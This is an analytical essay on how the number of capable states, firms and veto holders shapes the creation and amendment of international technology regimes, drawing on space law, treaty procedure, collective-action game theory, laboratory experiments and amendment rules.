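# How the Number of Capable Actors Affects the Creation and Amendment of International Technology Regimes

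## What a technology regime is and what counts as a capable actor

Diplomats and scholars often hold that international rules for a technology are easier to agree on while only a few states or firms can use it, and harder to change once many can. Outer space seems to fit this view. When states signed the Outer Space Treaty, the founding agreement of space law, in January 1967, only three of them had put a satellite into orbit on their own rockets. The Soviet Union and the United States had done so in the 1950s, and France followed on 26 November 1965 with a launch from the Algerian Sahara, according to CNES, the French space agency. Today the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), where states negotiate space law, has 110 members, and any one of them can block a decision by objecting. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026), written for the Secure World Foundation,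 a space-policy organisation, reports that the committee's June 2026 session ended without an agreed report, and so without an agreed agenda for 2027.

The figures three and 110 are not directly comparable, because three is the number of states that could launch and 110 is the number with a seat in the committee. The committee already had 24 members when the General Assembly made it permanent in 1959, according to *Members of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA). Only two states could launch anything at that point. The number of launching states has risen from three to about fourteen, counting every country that has ever launched.

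So whether larger numbers make agreement harder depends a good deal on what is being counted. This matters beyond space. Some people who want a treaty on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, argue for concluding it before more states and firms can train such models. Ruggie's *International responses to technology* already described the underlying worry in 1975, as a frequent complaint that new technology was outpacing the international organisations meant to manage it.

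### Regimes and agreements

Political scientists use "regime" for the arrangements by which states govern a shared matter. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the usual definition, which is the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written down or merely understood, on which the expectations of states and other actors converge in one area of world politics. Krasner defines each of the four terms, and space law has examples of them all. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right, such as the belief that space exploration should benefit all countries. Norms are general standards of behaviour stated as rights and obligations, such as a state's responsibility for what its companies do in orbit. Rules are specific instructions or prohibitions, the best known in space law being the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Decision-making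 procedures are the established ways of making and carrying out collective choices, such as the UN outer space committee's practice of deciding only when no member objects.

Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, adopts this definition and distinguishes regimes from agreements. A regime is the framework within which states strike many particular bargains, or agreements, over time. When the United States, Japan and the European Community agreed to cut a particular tariff, they worked within the rules and procedures of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, so they did not have to settle the basics again. Keohane compares regimes to contracts between partners with long-term aims, and warns against thinking of them as weak governments. States often change, bend or break the rules as circumstances demand, and nobody enforces them automatically. A regime gives its members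 a fairly stable idea of how the others will behave.

A technology regime consists of the treaties, standards, organizations and settled practices by which states and firms govern one technology or the place where people use it. The internet has a regime in this sense, although no treaty established it.

Krasner also distinguishes changes within a regime, which alter only its rules or procedures, from changes of the regime itself, which alter its principles or norms. In the 1970s, private banks took over much of the lending to countries with payments deficits. Krasner, following the political economist Benjamin Cohen, counts this as a change within the regime because access to the money still came with controls and conditions.

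The line is not always so easy to draw. In the same decade, rich countries gave poorer ones special tariff treatment, breaching the norm that each member treats all the others alike. The rich countries' governments called this a temporary exception, while Third World spokespeople saw the beginning of an order based on redistribution. Krasner concedes that observing behaviour cannot settle which side was right. Calling an amendment "minor" or "fundamental" requires the same kind of judgement.

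Susan Strange, writing in the same 1982 journal issue, objected that talk of regimes hid the power and interests that drive behaviour. She wrote that regimes are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceptions of national interest shift. If she is right, new capable states change behaviour directly, and the treaty text is a poor record of what has happened. Krasner allows for part of this with the idea of *weakening*, in which practice drifts away from rules that nobody has repealed. Spies who pose as diplomats weaken the rules on embassies without openly disputing them, whereas the Iranian groups that seized American diplomats, with their government's approval, rejected the rules outright. Because of weakening, a treaty can go decades without an amendment and still govern much less than it once did.

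### How states make and change a treaty

Most technology regimes centre on a treaty, and states make treaties in steps that can be years apart. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules, though the drafters of a new treaty can replace many of them with their own.

Government delegations first negotiate a text, either at a special conference or in a standing committee. They then adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. By default, all the states that took part in the drafting must consent to adoption, but an international conference can adopt a text by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. The voting rule therefore determines whether a single state can block adoption.

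States then sign the treaty. Signing usually creates no positive duties, as the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains, but until a signing state ratifies, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state binds itself by ratifying, which means depositing a signed instrument with the treaty's keeper, normally after winning approval at home. There is generally no deadline, and some states never ratify. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Outer Space Treaty*, a status page that its publisher stopped updating in April 2026, lists 116 states that had ratified the treaty and another 23 that had signed without ratifying. A state that missed the signing period can usually accede, which has the same legal effect as ratification and takes one step.

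A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, on whatever condition the drafters chose. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court needed 60 ratifications. If the drafters set no condition, the default is that every state that negotiated the text must first consent. The Outer Space Treaty entered into force on 10 October 1967, less than ten months after the General Assembly adopted it on 19 December 1966 (UNOOSA, *Status of International Agreements Relating to Activities in Outer Space*, 2020). A recent agreement on biodiversity in the high seas took longer. States adopted it in June 2023, and it met its conditions for entry into force only on 19 September 2025, as the United Nations announced.

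Amendment repeats most of this sequence. Under the Vienna Convention, every state that has consented to the treaty has the right to help negotiate an amendment, which binds only the states that accept it. Those states apply the new text among themselves and the old text with the other parties. Some treaties instead provide that an amendment, once in force, binds all parties.

New members can also raise the number of acceptances an amendment needs. The UN Secretary-General, the depositary for more than 550 multilateral treaties, counts all current parties, including those that joined after the amendment was adopted. If an amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, a treaty with 90 parties requires 60 acceptances. If 30 more states join while the amendment is pending, it needs 80, even if none of the new parties is capable of the activity the treaty governs.

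States can also change a treaty's rules without using its amendment clause. Two or more parties may modify the treaty among themselves if it does not forbid this and the change leaves the other parties' rights and the treaty's purpose intact. States may also write a separate implementing agreement, as they did in 1994 for the seabed provisions of the Law of the Sea Convention.

The last step is withdrawal. A state can leave under the treaty's terms or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state must give twelve months' notice and show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. States always negotiate knowing that any of them might stay out or leave. Keohane expects states to join regimes whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks. No higher authority can compel them to join, so a capable state that dislikes the terms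 can decline.

### Capable actors, parties and veto holders

Three numbers run through the argument about technology regimes, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

A *capable actor* is a state or firm that can itself carry out the governed activity at a scale that matters. By January 1967 Britain, Canada and Italy also had satellites in orbit, but they had relied on American rockets to launch them. By September 2026 more than eighty countries had operated satellites, several times the number that had ever launched one. Which count is right depends on the rule. The launching states are the capable actors for a rule about rockets, but a rule about collisions in orbit would have to reach everyone who operates a satellite. Deciding what scale matters also requires judgement. France, for example, joined the list of launching states with a 42-kilogram test satellite.

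A *party* is a state bound by a treaty, whether or not it can do what the treaty governs. Most of the 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty cannot launch a satellite.

A *veto holder* is an actor that can stop a decision or an amendment by refusing to agree to it. A veto holder does not have to be a party to the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force only after every state listed in its annex has ratified it, so a listed state can keep the treaty from binding anyone by not ratifying it. A veto holder does not have to be a capable actor either. The space committee decides by consensus, a practice it adopted at its second meeting according to UNOOSA's *Introduction to the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2025), so members with no space programme have the same power to object as members with large ones.

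The committee's latest enlargement shows that the numbers of veto holders, launching states and treaty parties can change separately. States join the committee by a decision of the UN General Assembly, most recently *Increase in the membership of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses* (2025), but become parties to the treaty by ratifying it. Côte d'Ivoire, the Gambia, Honduras, Maldives, Malta and Zimbabwe took seats in 2026, which added six veto holders but no launching states. A seat did not by itself make any of them a party to the treaty.

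Martinez argues that this growth makes consensus harder to reach and weakens what the members agree on. This is plausible, and Martinez follows the committee closely, but the dispute described in most detail doesn't illustrate it well. In February 2026 the United States rejected the term "developing countries" in the committee's documents, and in June China and several other delegations resisted the substitutes. Two of the most capable space powers were on opposite sides, and they could have deadlocked a committee of 24 too. Martinez also blames tension among the major space powers and a UN cash shortage that cut the session from eight days to seven.

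If a handful of capable actors could achieve most of a regime's purpose by cooperating among themselves, this critical group may matter more than all the others combined. For some purposes, its size is therefore more useful to know than any of these totals.

### Why firms count although they cannot vote

The Vienna Convention applies to treaties between states, so only states can be parties under it. A company cannot adopt a text, ratify it or vote on an amendment. The space committee admits organisations as observers (62 in 2026), but Martinez says it "is, and will remain, a forum of states".

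Firms still count as capable actors because, in many technologies, they carry out the activity being governed. Levy, Young and Zürn, in a survey of research on regimes, describe regimes as institutions that influence the behaviour of "states and their subjects". A treaty limit on a chemical achieves nothing until the companies that make the chemical produce less of it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes governments responsible for securing this, since a state must perform its treaties in good faith and cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A government that doubts it can control its firms therefore has a reason to refuse a treaty, and firms with something to lose can lobby it to refuse.

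Where a government licenses every operator, as with satellite launches, it can mostly answer for its firms, and adding the country to its own launch companies would count the same rockets twice. It therefore makes sense to count states and firms separately. The two counts can differ considerably, since two states and a dozen companies may have the same technology. In some regimes, firms also act independently of their governments. A company that runs a network decides for itself whether to adopt a new internet standard, and its government cannot adopt the standard on its behalf by ratifying it.

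### Five regimes and how to judge them

| Subject | Main instrument and year | Body that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Outer space | Outer Space Treaty (1967) | UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space |
| Nuclear materials | Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968) | Conferences of the parties; the International Atomic Energy Agency for inspections |
| Deep seabed | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, Part XI (1982) | International Seabed Authority |
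| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Meeting of the Parties |
| Internet | Internet Protocol (1981) | Internet Engineering Task Force, an open standards group |

"Decides" covers a wide range of powers. The space committee negotiates texts that states may accept or reject, while the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten some limits by a decision that binds all of them. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes standards that no network has to use.

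One measure of how easy such a regime was to create is whether states (or, for the internet, engineers) adopted a text at all. Adoption alone is weak evidence, because a conference can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote over the objections of the states able to do what it governs. It therefore matters just as much whether the capable actors then joined. The other measure is time, both from the start of negotiation to adoption and from adoption to entry into force. The second period may be long only because parliaments are busy.

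Amendment needs a slightly different test, because counting formal amendments misses too much. States can also change a regime through an implementing agreement, a decision of the parties, a common policy among exporters or a new technical standard. Each route has its own veto holders, so an increase in the number of capable actors may block one and leave another open. For each regime, one therefore needs to know whether the rules changed, by which route, and whether the principles and norms changed too. Strange's warning also applies here, so where the text has stayed the same, one has to check whether the capable actors still behave as it requires.

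The sample of five regimes is small, and it is biased because it includes only regimes that formed. If a large number of capable actors sometimes prevents a regime from forming, the clearest cases would be technologies missing from the table.

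## Why the number of actors should matter for agreement

Most of the argument about numbers goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, whose *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) set out why people with a common interest so often fail to act on it. Collective goods, such as clean air or a union wage, benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed, so each member would rather somebody else provided them. Olson expected this problem to grow with the group, for three reasons. Each member of a larger group gets a smaller share of the total benefit, and so has less reason to contribute. A larger group is also less likely to contain one or a few members who gain enough to provide the good by themselves. Finally, a larger group costs more to organise, and somebody has to cover that cost before the group gets anything.

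The first reason depends on the kind of good, as John Chamberlin pointed out in *Provision of Collective Goods as a Function of Group Size* (1974). Each new member of a cartel that divides a fixed profit reduces the others' shares, but a new state can benefit from the protection of the ozone layer without reducing the benefit to others. Technology regimes involve both kinds of good. Room in orbit becomes scarcer as more operators arrive, but a public register of satellites is just as useful to each reader however many people use it.

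The second reason implies that inequality among states can help. Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) that the largest members of NATO carried a disproportionate share of its costs because they gained enough from the common defence to pay for much of it whatever the others did. On this view, ten states may do better if one is much larger than the others than if all are equal.

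Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, applied the argument to states. No higher government enforces their bargains, so states have to do it themselves, by answering cooperation with cooperation and cheating with cheating. This can work well between two states, but Oye expects it to get harder as numbers rise, partly because each state has to recognise who has cheated. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, cannot tell cheating from compliance, or is too weak at home to respond to either.

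Punishing a cheat is even harder. Oye uses the prisoners' dilemma, in which each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Suppose the police hold 20 suspects, and one confession can convict them all on the main charge. If one suspect confesses, the other 19 can retaliate only by confessing next time, which also punishes everyone who stayed silent. Retaliation can therefore spread cheating instead of stopping it.

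Oye's remaining point is that bargaining gets harder as the number of actors grows. Two governments struggled to find common ground in the Cuban missile crisis, and the powers of 1914 had far more trouble working out whose interests mattered and what each would do. The number of pairs of states that might need to settle something between them is a rough measure of this difficulty. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 2 states make 1 pair, and the 28 states on the UN space committee when it drafted the Outer Space Treaty made 378. The committee's present 110 members make 5,995.

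That count overstates the work, since states rarely negotiate pair by pair. A chair who takes everyone's objections to a single draft needs 110 conversations instead of 5,995. But if the committee decides by consensus, the draft still has to satisfy all 110 governments, and the chair cannot make their interests more alike.

### The simplest participation game

Economists have expressed Olson's claim in a short algebraic model that shows what depends on the number of actors and what does not. The version here follows *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012), which takes it from the economist Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties.

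In a simple model, *N* identical countries each choose whether to cooperate, for example by giving up a dangerous activity, or carry on as before. Cooperating lowers a country's payoff by *c* and raises every country's payoff, including its own, by *b*. If *z* countries cooperate, each of them gets *bz* − *c* and each of the others gets *bz*. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 2.5, a country that cooperates alone gets 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so without an agreement no country cooperates and every country gets zero.

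Now suppose countries can choose whether to join an agreement whose members decide together what is best for the group. With *k* members, cooperating gives each one *kb* − *c*, so they will cooperate only if *kb* is at least *c*. Two members would each lose 0.5 by cooperating, so an agreement of two does nothing. Three members would each gain 0.5, so they cooperate.

Membership also stops at three. If one of the three left, the other two would stop their efforts and the country that left would get zero instead of 0.5, so nobody leaves. A fourth country already gets 3 from the members' efforts and would get only 4 − 2.5, or 1.5, by joining, so it stays out. For the same reason, an agreement of four would lose a member. The only stable size is the smallest whole number *k* for which *kb* is at least *c*, so it does not depend on *N*.

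*N* does matter for how much the agreement achieves. Each cooperating country adds *Nb* − *c* to the world's total, so full cooperation is worth *N*(*Nb* − *c*) and the stable agreement is worth *k*(*Nb* − *c*). The stable agreement therefore achieves *k*/*N* of what full cooperation would.

| Countries | Members | Gain if all cooperate | Gain from the stable agreement | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
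| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 3 | 75 | 22.5 | 30% |
| 100 | 3 | 9,750 | 292.5 | 3% |

So in this game, having more countries does not stop an agreement from forming. The same three countries make the same bargain whether the world has 3 countries or 100, and the total benefit rises with *N* because more countries gain from it. But the share of the possible gain that the agreement achieves falls sharply as *N* grows.

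In the game, every country is able to cooperate, which is not true for most technologies. Suppose that 100 countries feel the effects of an activity but only five can carry it out, so only those five have anything to give up. Three of them will still form the agreement, and it will capture three-fifths of the possible gain. That share therefore falls as the number of capable actors grows. States that benefit but are not capable do not weaken the agreement unless it gives them a veto.

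In this game, the agreement also gets bigger as the cost of cooperation rises. With ten countries and a cost of 9.5, cooperation is worthwhile only if all ten take part, so all ten join and achieve the full possible gain, which is only 5. With a cost of 2.5, three members produced a gain of 22.5. Full participation in a treaty may therefore be a sign that there was little to gain from it.

### When countries can retaliate

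The simple game leaves out repeated dealings between countries. Standard results known as the folk theorems show that when a game repeats without end, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in groups of any size by threatening to stop cooperating if anyone cheats. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that these results do not refute Olson, because the threats are often not believable.

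The harshest threat is to stop cooperating forever after a single offence. Each country would carry it out if it expected the others to do so. But diplomats can talk to one another, and once the offence was over they would all prefer to drop the punishment and start again. A country that foresees this has little reason to fear the threat. Barrett therefore considers a milder rule, under which a country that has cheated must cooperate for a while as the others benefit without cooperating. After that, everyone cooperates again.

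In the earlier example, with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 2.5, each of the other countries gets 1 while the offender makes amends. If they forgave the offender and all resumed cooperation at once, each would get *N* − 2.5. With three countries that is 0.5, so they prefer to punish. With four it is 1.5, so they prefer to forgive, and the threat of punishment is not credible. Full cooperation therefore holds with up to three countries but fails with four.

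In Barrett's general condition, the benefit from each cooperating country can differ between those who cooperate (*d*) and those who do not (*b*). Full cooperation can last only if the number of countries, *N*, is no larger than (*b* + *c*)/*d*, where *c* is the cost of cooperating. What counts as a "small" number of countries therefore depends on the problem. In Barrett's examples, the limit is two countries under one set of payoffs, four under another and 150 under a third. In the case of 150, however, cooperating has a cost of 149 and each cooperating country brings a benefit of 1, so full cooperation leaves each country better off by just 1. Across the model, the more countries can cooperate fully, the less they gain from it.

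Barrett applies this to the ozone treaty, which nearly every country joined. Barrett estimates that the benefits of banning the most harmful chemicals were so large relative to the costs that each industrial country would have banned them alone. The treaty still had to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to non-members.

Barrett also considers the case in which states always keep their promises, as some international lawyers believe they mostly do. This hardly changes the limit on numbers, and does not change it at all if *b* equals *d*. A state that honours every treaty it signs can still decline to sign, and in the model deterring this appears harder than deterring states from breaking treaties they have signed.

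Later work has shown that much of the pessimism depends on assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions. Karp and Simon let countries choose how much to cut and find that a stable agreement never exceeds three members if each extra cut brings the same benefit and the cost of each extra cut rises at a constant or accelerating rate. Without that assumption about costs, a stable agreement can be of any size. A country deciding whether to join compares what it loses by cutting more with what it gains when the other members cut more in response. The gain can exceed the loss if its joining makes it worthwhile for all members to adopt a new technology and so cut much more. The country then stays because the others would return to the old technology if it left. Karp and Simon give the example of countries that generate electricity from some mix of coal, gas and solar power.

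Their survey of the field mentions other ways to overcome this problem. Agreements with modest aims may do better than those that seek the full gain from cooperation. If a technology gets cheaper or more useful as more countries adopt it, joining can become the best choice once enough others have joined. Barrett's model also leaves out differences between countries and any way to exclude outsiders from the benefits. These limits leave a narrower claim, that large numbers are a serious obstacle when staying out is attractive and one country's entry does little to change what the others do.

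### Evidence from the laboratory

Experiments have tested Olson's claim directly and do not support it in its simple form. In the usual design, each player divides tokens between a private account, which pays only that player, and a group account, which pays every member a fixed fraction of each token contributed. If the fraction is 0.30, a player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.30, but the group as a whole receives 1.2 for that token if it has 4 members and 30 if it has 100.

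Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams used this design with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 in *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1994). At a return of 0.30, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than the groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size made no clear difference. Contributions dropped when some groups of 40 had a return of just 0.03, which makes a token worth 1.2 to the whole group, the same as for 4 players at 0.30. In *Public Good Provision by Large Groups* (2019), Joachim Weimann and colleagues ran groups of 60 and 100 with very small individual returns and found that large groups could provide the good about as well as small ones.

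One plausible reading is that people respond to how much good a contribution does, and a token does more good in a larger group if the individual return is held fixed. But in *Cooperation in Small Groups* (2015), Daniele Nosenzo, Simone Quercia and Martin Sefton found that groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the return was low, and less when it was high. Pairs cooperated most, as one would expect from Oye, since a player in a pair knows exactly whom to blame.

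These experimental results may carry over only partly to states. The players are mostly students, the stakes are small and, in the standard design, nobody can negotiate, sign anything or leave. Isaac and colleagues often rewarded their large groups with extra course credit. Negotiators answer to ministries and voters, so their own wish to be generous may count for little. FAO's *Encounters between AG and PD players in large groups*, an analysis of cooperation over shared resources, describes people who see only the overall result and cannot remember who did what, and so have no reason to build a good reputation. States are never anonymous in this way, although their conduct may be hidden, because there are only about 200 governments and they can keep track of one another.

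Experiments that let players join or refuse an agreement come closer to treaty-making. Karp and Simon report that three such studies, all published in 2009, found moderate support for the prediction that, in the simplest game, few players will join. The laboratory evidence is therefore stronger for the idea that staying out is tempting than for the idea that group size in itself makes people selfish.

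### Agreements among the few that matter

If large groups do cooperate less, one remedy is to leave most actors out. The economist Thomas Schelling supplied the basic idea in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), where he looked for the smallest number of actors who come out ahead by cooperating even if everyone else free-rides. In the worked game above, that number is three.

A regime's critical group must meet a stricter condition than Schelling's, because its cooperation must achieve most of the regime's purpose. If three of 100 identical countries meet Schelling's condition, their cooperation still achieves only 3 per cent of what is possible. Eighty would have to cooperate to reach 80 per cent. A critical group can be small only where a few states account for most of the activity. If three states launched 80 per cent of the world's satellites, a rule among those three would cover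 most of the problem.

David Victor, a political scientist who studies climate policy, based a negotiating strategy on this kind of concentration. In *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011), he argued that UN climate talks among nearly 200 governments had produced shallow commitments, although a dozen or so large emitters accounted for most of the emissions. He proposed that those countries start in a small club, each offering what it would do alone and what more it would do if others matched it. Other states could join later on the club's terms. His model was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which began in 1947 with 23 members and grew into the World Trade Organization.

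Oye had already listed the drawbacks of this approach. A smaller group usually means smaller gains, since free trade in one region is worth less than free trade everywhere. Outsiders who lose by the arrangement may try to undermine it. And for some purposes nobody can be left out. A country can lower tariffs for one partner and not another, but if 15 states agree to deny an adversary a piece of military equipment, one other supplier can defeat the agreement by selling it. A club is therefore more likely to be enough when the goal is to reduce the total amount of something than when it is to stop it from happening even once.

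Snidal, a political scientist, made a more general case for small groups in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). He was answering scholars who claimed that international cooperation needs one dominant state and decays as that state declines. Building on Schelling's number, he argued that a few middle-sized states can provide the good together. The leader's decline may even help, because the states just below it can no longer assume that it will provide the good. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) reach a related result with a formal model, in which a very large leading state forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute a great deal, while a smaller leader forms a broader one. Both arguments suggest that the spread of capability from one state to a few may be harmless or even useful, but they mainly concern that change rather than the spread from a few states to many.

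Large organisations can also contain small groups. Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, observes that the United States defined the postwar economic order by general principles and fairly low barriers to entry, so that poor and weak states could hope to take part. But the leading economies did much of the bargaining inside these open organisations, and the rest accepted or adjusted the results. That method came under strain when weaker states later demanded a real voice, as in the negotiations on the law of the sea. Kahler argues that large conferences can still cope by delegating to spokesmen chosen by coalitions and to small groups that draft texts for the whole conference to consider. This works only if the other states trust the drafters, or at least have no better alternative.

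### How numbers shape institutions

All of this assumes that states respond to large numbers of actors by changing how they organise. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), turned that assumption into a set of predictions. They separate the number of actors whose conduct affects an issue from the membership of the institution that deals with it. States decide the membership, while the number of actors depends on circumstances, including earlier political choices. This resembles the distinction between parties and capable actors, except that the number of actors also includes states that are merely affected by the issue.

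The companion article *Rational Design* (2001) reports the results of eight case studies, each of which checked the predictions that applied to its subject.

| As the number of actors rises | Reason given | Result in the case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements cover more issues | Varied members can trade concessions | No test |
| Central bodies do more of the work | One negotiation replaces many | Supported twice |
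| Each state has less control | Many vetoes lead to paralysis | Contradicted once |
| Large contributors get more say, where members are unequal | Others need them to take part | Supported once, with reservations |
| Rules become harder to adjust | Renegotiation costs more | Supported once |

This evidence is thin, with five tests across eight cases, and the authors say that the number of actors played only a modest part in the results. Uncertainty and disputes over who gets what mattered more.

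The theory's contradicted prediction is that states give up their vetoes as a group grows, because each gains when the others lose theirs. The European Union did move towards majority voting as it expanded, but states kept individual control over international aviation because air travel affected security and national prestige. The UN space committee has also kept consensus throughout its growth. If states will not give up their vetoes as numbers rise, the remedy the theory relies on is missing where members care most about control.

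The prediction about adjustment bears directly on amendment. Koremenos and colleagues give two reasons for it: renegotiation takes longer with more parties, and each party can hold up the new bargain to get a better share. They note that commodity agreements among some forty countries are renegotiated much less often than monetary arrangements among the seven large economies of the G7. States may therefore prefer another kind of flexibility, such as escape clauses in the original text or a body with the power to adjust its terms. The more parties there are, the more the regime then depends on what its first drafters anticipated.

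The case studies also went against the prediction that states would restrict membership when cheating was tempting, which would have supported the case for small clubs. All three studies that examined this found otherwise. An agreement can leave out bystanders, but it needs every state whose conduct it is trying to change. If factories upstream pollute a river, for example, the countries downstream gain nothing by keeping the polluting country out of the agreement.

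### Why early agreements may be weak

Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that a strong agreement is least likely while few states have the technology, although everything so far suggests that this is when states should settle the rules.

When a technology is new, a few states have it and enjoy most of its benefits, while the others bear part of its risks. The states that have it want rules that leave them free, and the others want controls or a share of the gains. Rabitz finds this split in several fields. Nuclear-armed states tend to oppose disarmament initiatives that states without such weapons favour. States that are strong in cyberwarfare are less interested in international controls. Spacefaring states want rules that protect their commercial returns, and other states want a share of those returns. The more lopsided the distribution of the technology,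 the further apart the two sides are and the less both stand to gain from an agreement.

Uncertainty also makes agreement harder. Early on, nobody knows exactly what the technology will do, whether it will be profitable or how dangerous it is, so governments disagree about what a deal would be worth to them. They settle for declarations, guidelines and other nonbinding texts. As the technology spreads and people learn more about it, both obstacles shrink, and states can agree on firmer rules.

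By then, however, the technology has become part of the economy. Companies, regulators, universities and armed forces have organised themselves around it, and changing course is expensive. Scholars call this *lock-in*. The early, non-binding rules contribute to lock-in because negotiators build on the text they already have. Rabitz therefore expects rules to become more binding over time without changing much in substance. This resembles the dilemma of control that David Collingridge described in 1980, in which society can easily steer a technology only before it understands the consequences.

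Rabitz illustrates the early stage with synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things. A few industrialised countries and China do most of the research. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidance on modified mosquitoes, and the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have adopted non-binding decisions that mostly repeat existing duties. Poorer countries have asked for technology transfer, a share of the benefits or protection from the risks, while the United States in particular has resisted rules that might burden its firms or weaken their patents.

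Nuclear power illustrates the later stage. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France built the first nuclear power reactors in the 1950s, and by 2024 reactors were running in 32 countries. Within a year of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states adopted two treaties, one on giving notice of accidents and one on helping after them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. According to Rabitz, these treaties largely made existing guidance binding and left reporting, review and the closure of unsafe reactors weakly regulated. Rabitz takes the small change in substance, even after such a shock, as evidence of lock-in.

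The theory covers deals between states that have a technology and states that lack it, whose interests are opposed. The games leave this out, because Barrett's countries are identical and all want the same thing. Having few capable actors may make it easier for them to agree with one another but harder for them to agree with everyone else. Which effect matters more depends on whose conduct the rule must change. Two states that fear each other's weapons can bargain alone, but if they also want 150 others never to acquire such weapons, they have to offer those states something. Rabitz accepts that trades across unrelated issues can sometimes make such deals possible. Rabitz also acknowledges an older line of research that sees concentrated power as helpful, because a few strong states can create and maintain rules.

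The argument's logic supports it more firmly than the two cases do. Rabitz infers lock-in by comparing the nuclear rules with better ones that states might have adopted, which nobody can observe. States also adopted binding treaties on liability for nuclear accidents in 1960 and 1963, when few countries ran reactors, and the binding Outer Space Treaty when three states could launch a satellite. Chernobyl influenced the timing of the nuclear safety treaties at least as much as the gradual spread of reactors did. Spread also does not always reduce concentration by much, since China, France and the United States together still have half of the world's reactors.

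Koremenos and colleagues point out that uncertainty about consequences may also make cooperation easier in some conditions. A government that cannot tell whether it will end up among the winners has a reason to accept rules that are fair to both sides. On this reasoning, early talks have an advantage that disappears as states learn where they stand. For frontier AI, however, Rabitz expects governments' preferences to diverge because of deep uncertainty about risks and benefits and the concentration of research in a few places.

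Durability is the last point in dispute. Keohane argues in *After Hegemony* that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so one formed in good conditions can survive worse ones. This supports the case for early agreement, since a treaty concluded among few capable actors may survive the arrival of many. But weaknesses can last too. In Rabitz's nuclear case, the safety regime survived Chernobyl with most of its weaknesses intact.

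## How amendment rules decide how many states can block a change

Two treaties with the same hundred parties can differ greatly in how easily they change, because the amendment clause in one may let any party block an amendment while the clause in the other may let none do so. If a treaty has no amendment clause, Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply.

Under that default rule, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so parties can end up under different versions of one treaty. A state that joins later becomes a party to the amended treaty, and also to the original treaty in relation to any party that never accepted the change.

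If 60 of a treaty's 90 parties accept an amendment, the new text governs only 1,770 of the 4,005 pairs of parties, or 44 per cent. This share matters most for duties that states owe one another, but for a ban on a chemical, it matters more which states have not accepted. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015, gives the example of the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants. Its parties added 20 substances to the original 12, but Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China eleven. India and China have large chemical industries, so their missing acceptances matter more than their share of the nearly 200 parties would suggest.

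### Who can block under each rule

| Rule | Who can stop an amendment | Whom it usually binds |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any one party | Parties that ratify |
| Majority vote, then ratification | Enough parties to defeat the vote or withhold the required ratifications | Parties that ratify |
| Consent of named states | Any named state | Varies by treaty |
| Weighted or double majority | Any state or group with a large enough share of the votes | Often all parties |
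| Tacit acceptance | Enough parties objecting before a deadline | All parties that have not objected |
| Decision without ratification | Enough parties to defeat the vote | All parties |

Some consensus rules are stricter than others. Under the Arctic states' agreement on oil spills, an amendment takes effect only when all eight parties have completed their domestic procedures. Under the treaty on crop genetic resources, the parties present must reach consensus on the text, but once two-thirds of the parties ratify the amendment, it takes effect for those that ratified. A government that dislikes an amendment can therefore avoid the embarrassment of objecting by letting the text pass and never ratifying it.

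No single state can block an amendment to the UN climate convention. If the parties cannot reach consensus, three-quarters of those voting can adopt an amendment, which takes effect for the states that accept it once three-quarters of all parties have done so. A quarter of the parties plus one can therefore keep an amendment from taking effect by delaying their acceptance.

Other treaties give a veto to certain states by name. Amending the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water takes a majority of the parties, including all three original ones: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia) and Britain. In January 1991 other parties held a conference to extend the ban to underground tests, but the United States blocked the change by opposing it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also specifies states whose consent an amendment needs. A rule like the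 test-ban treaty's keeps the number of individual vetoes fixed, however many states join or acquire the technology.

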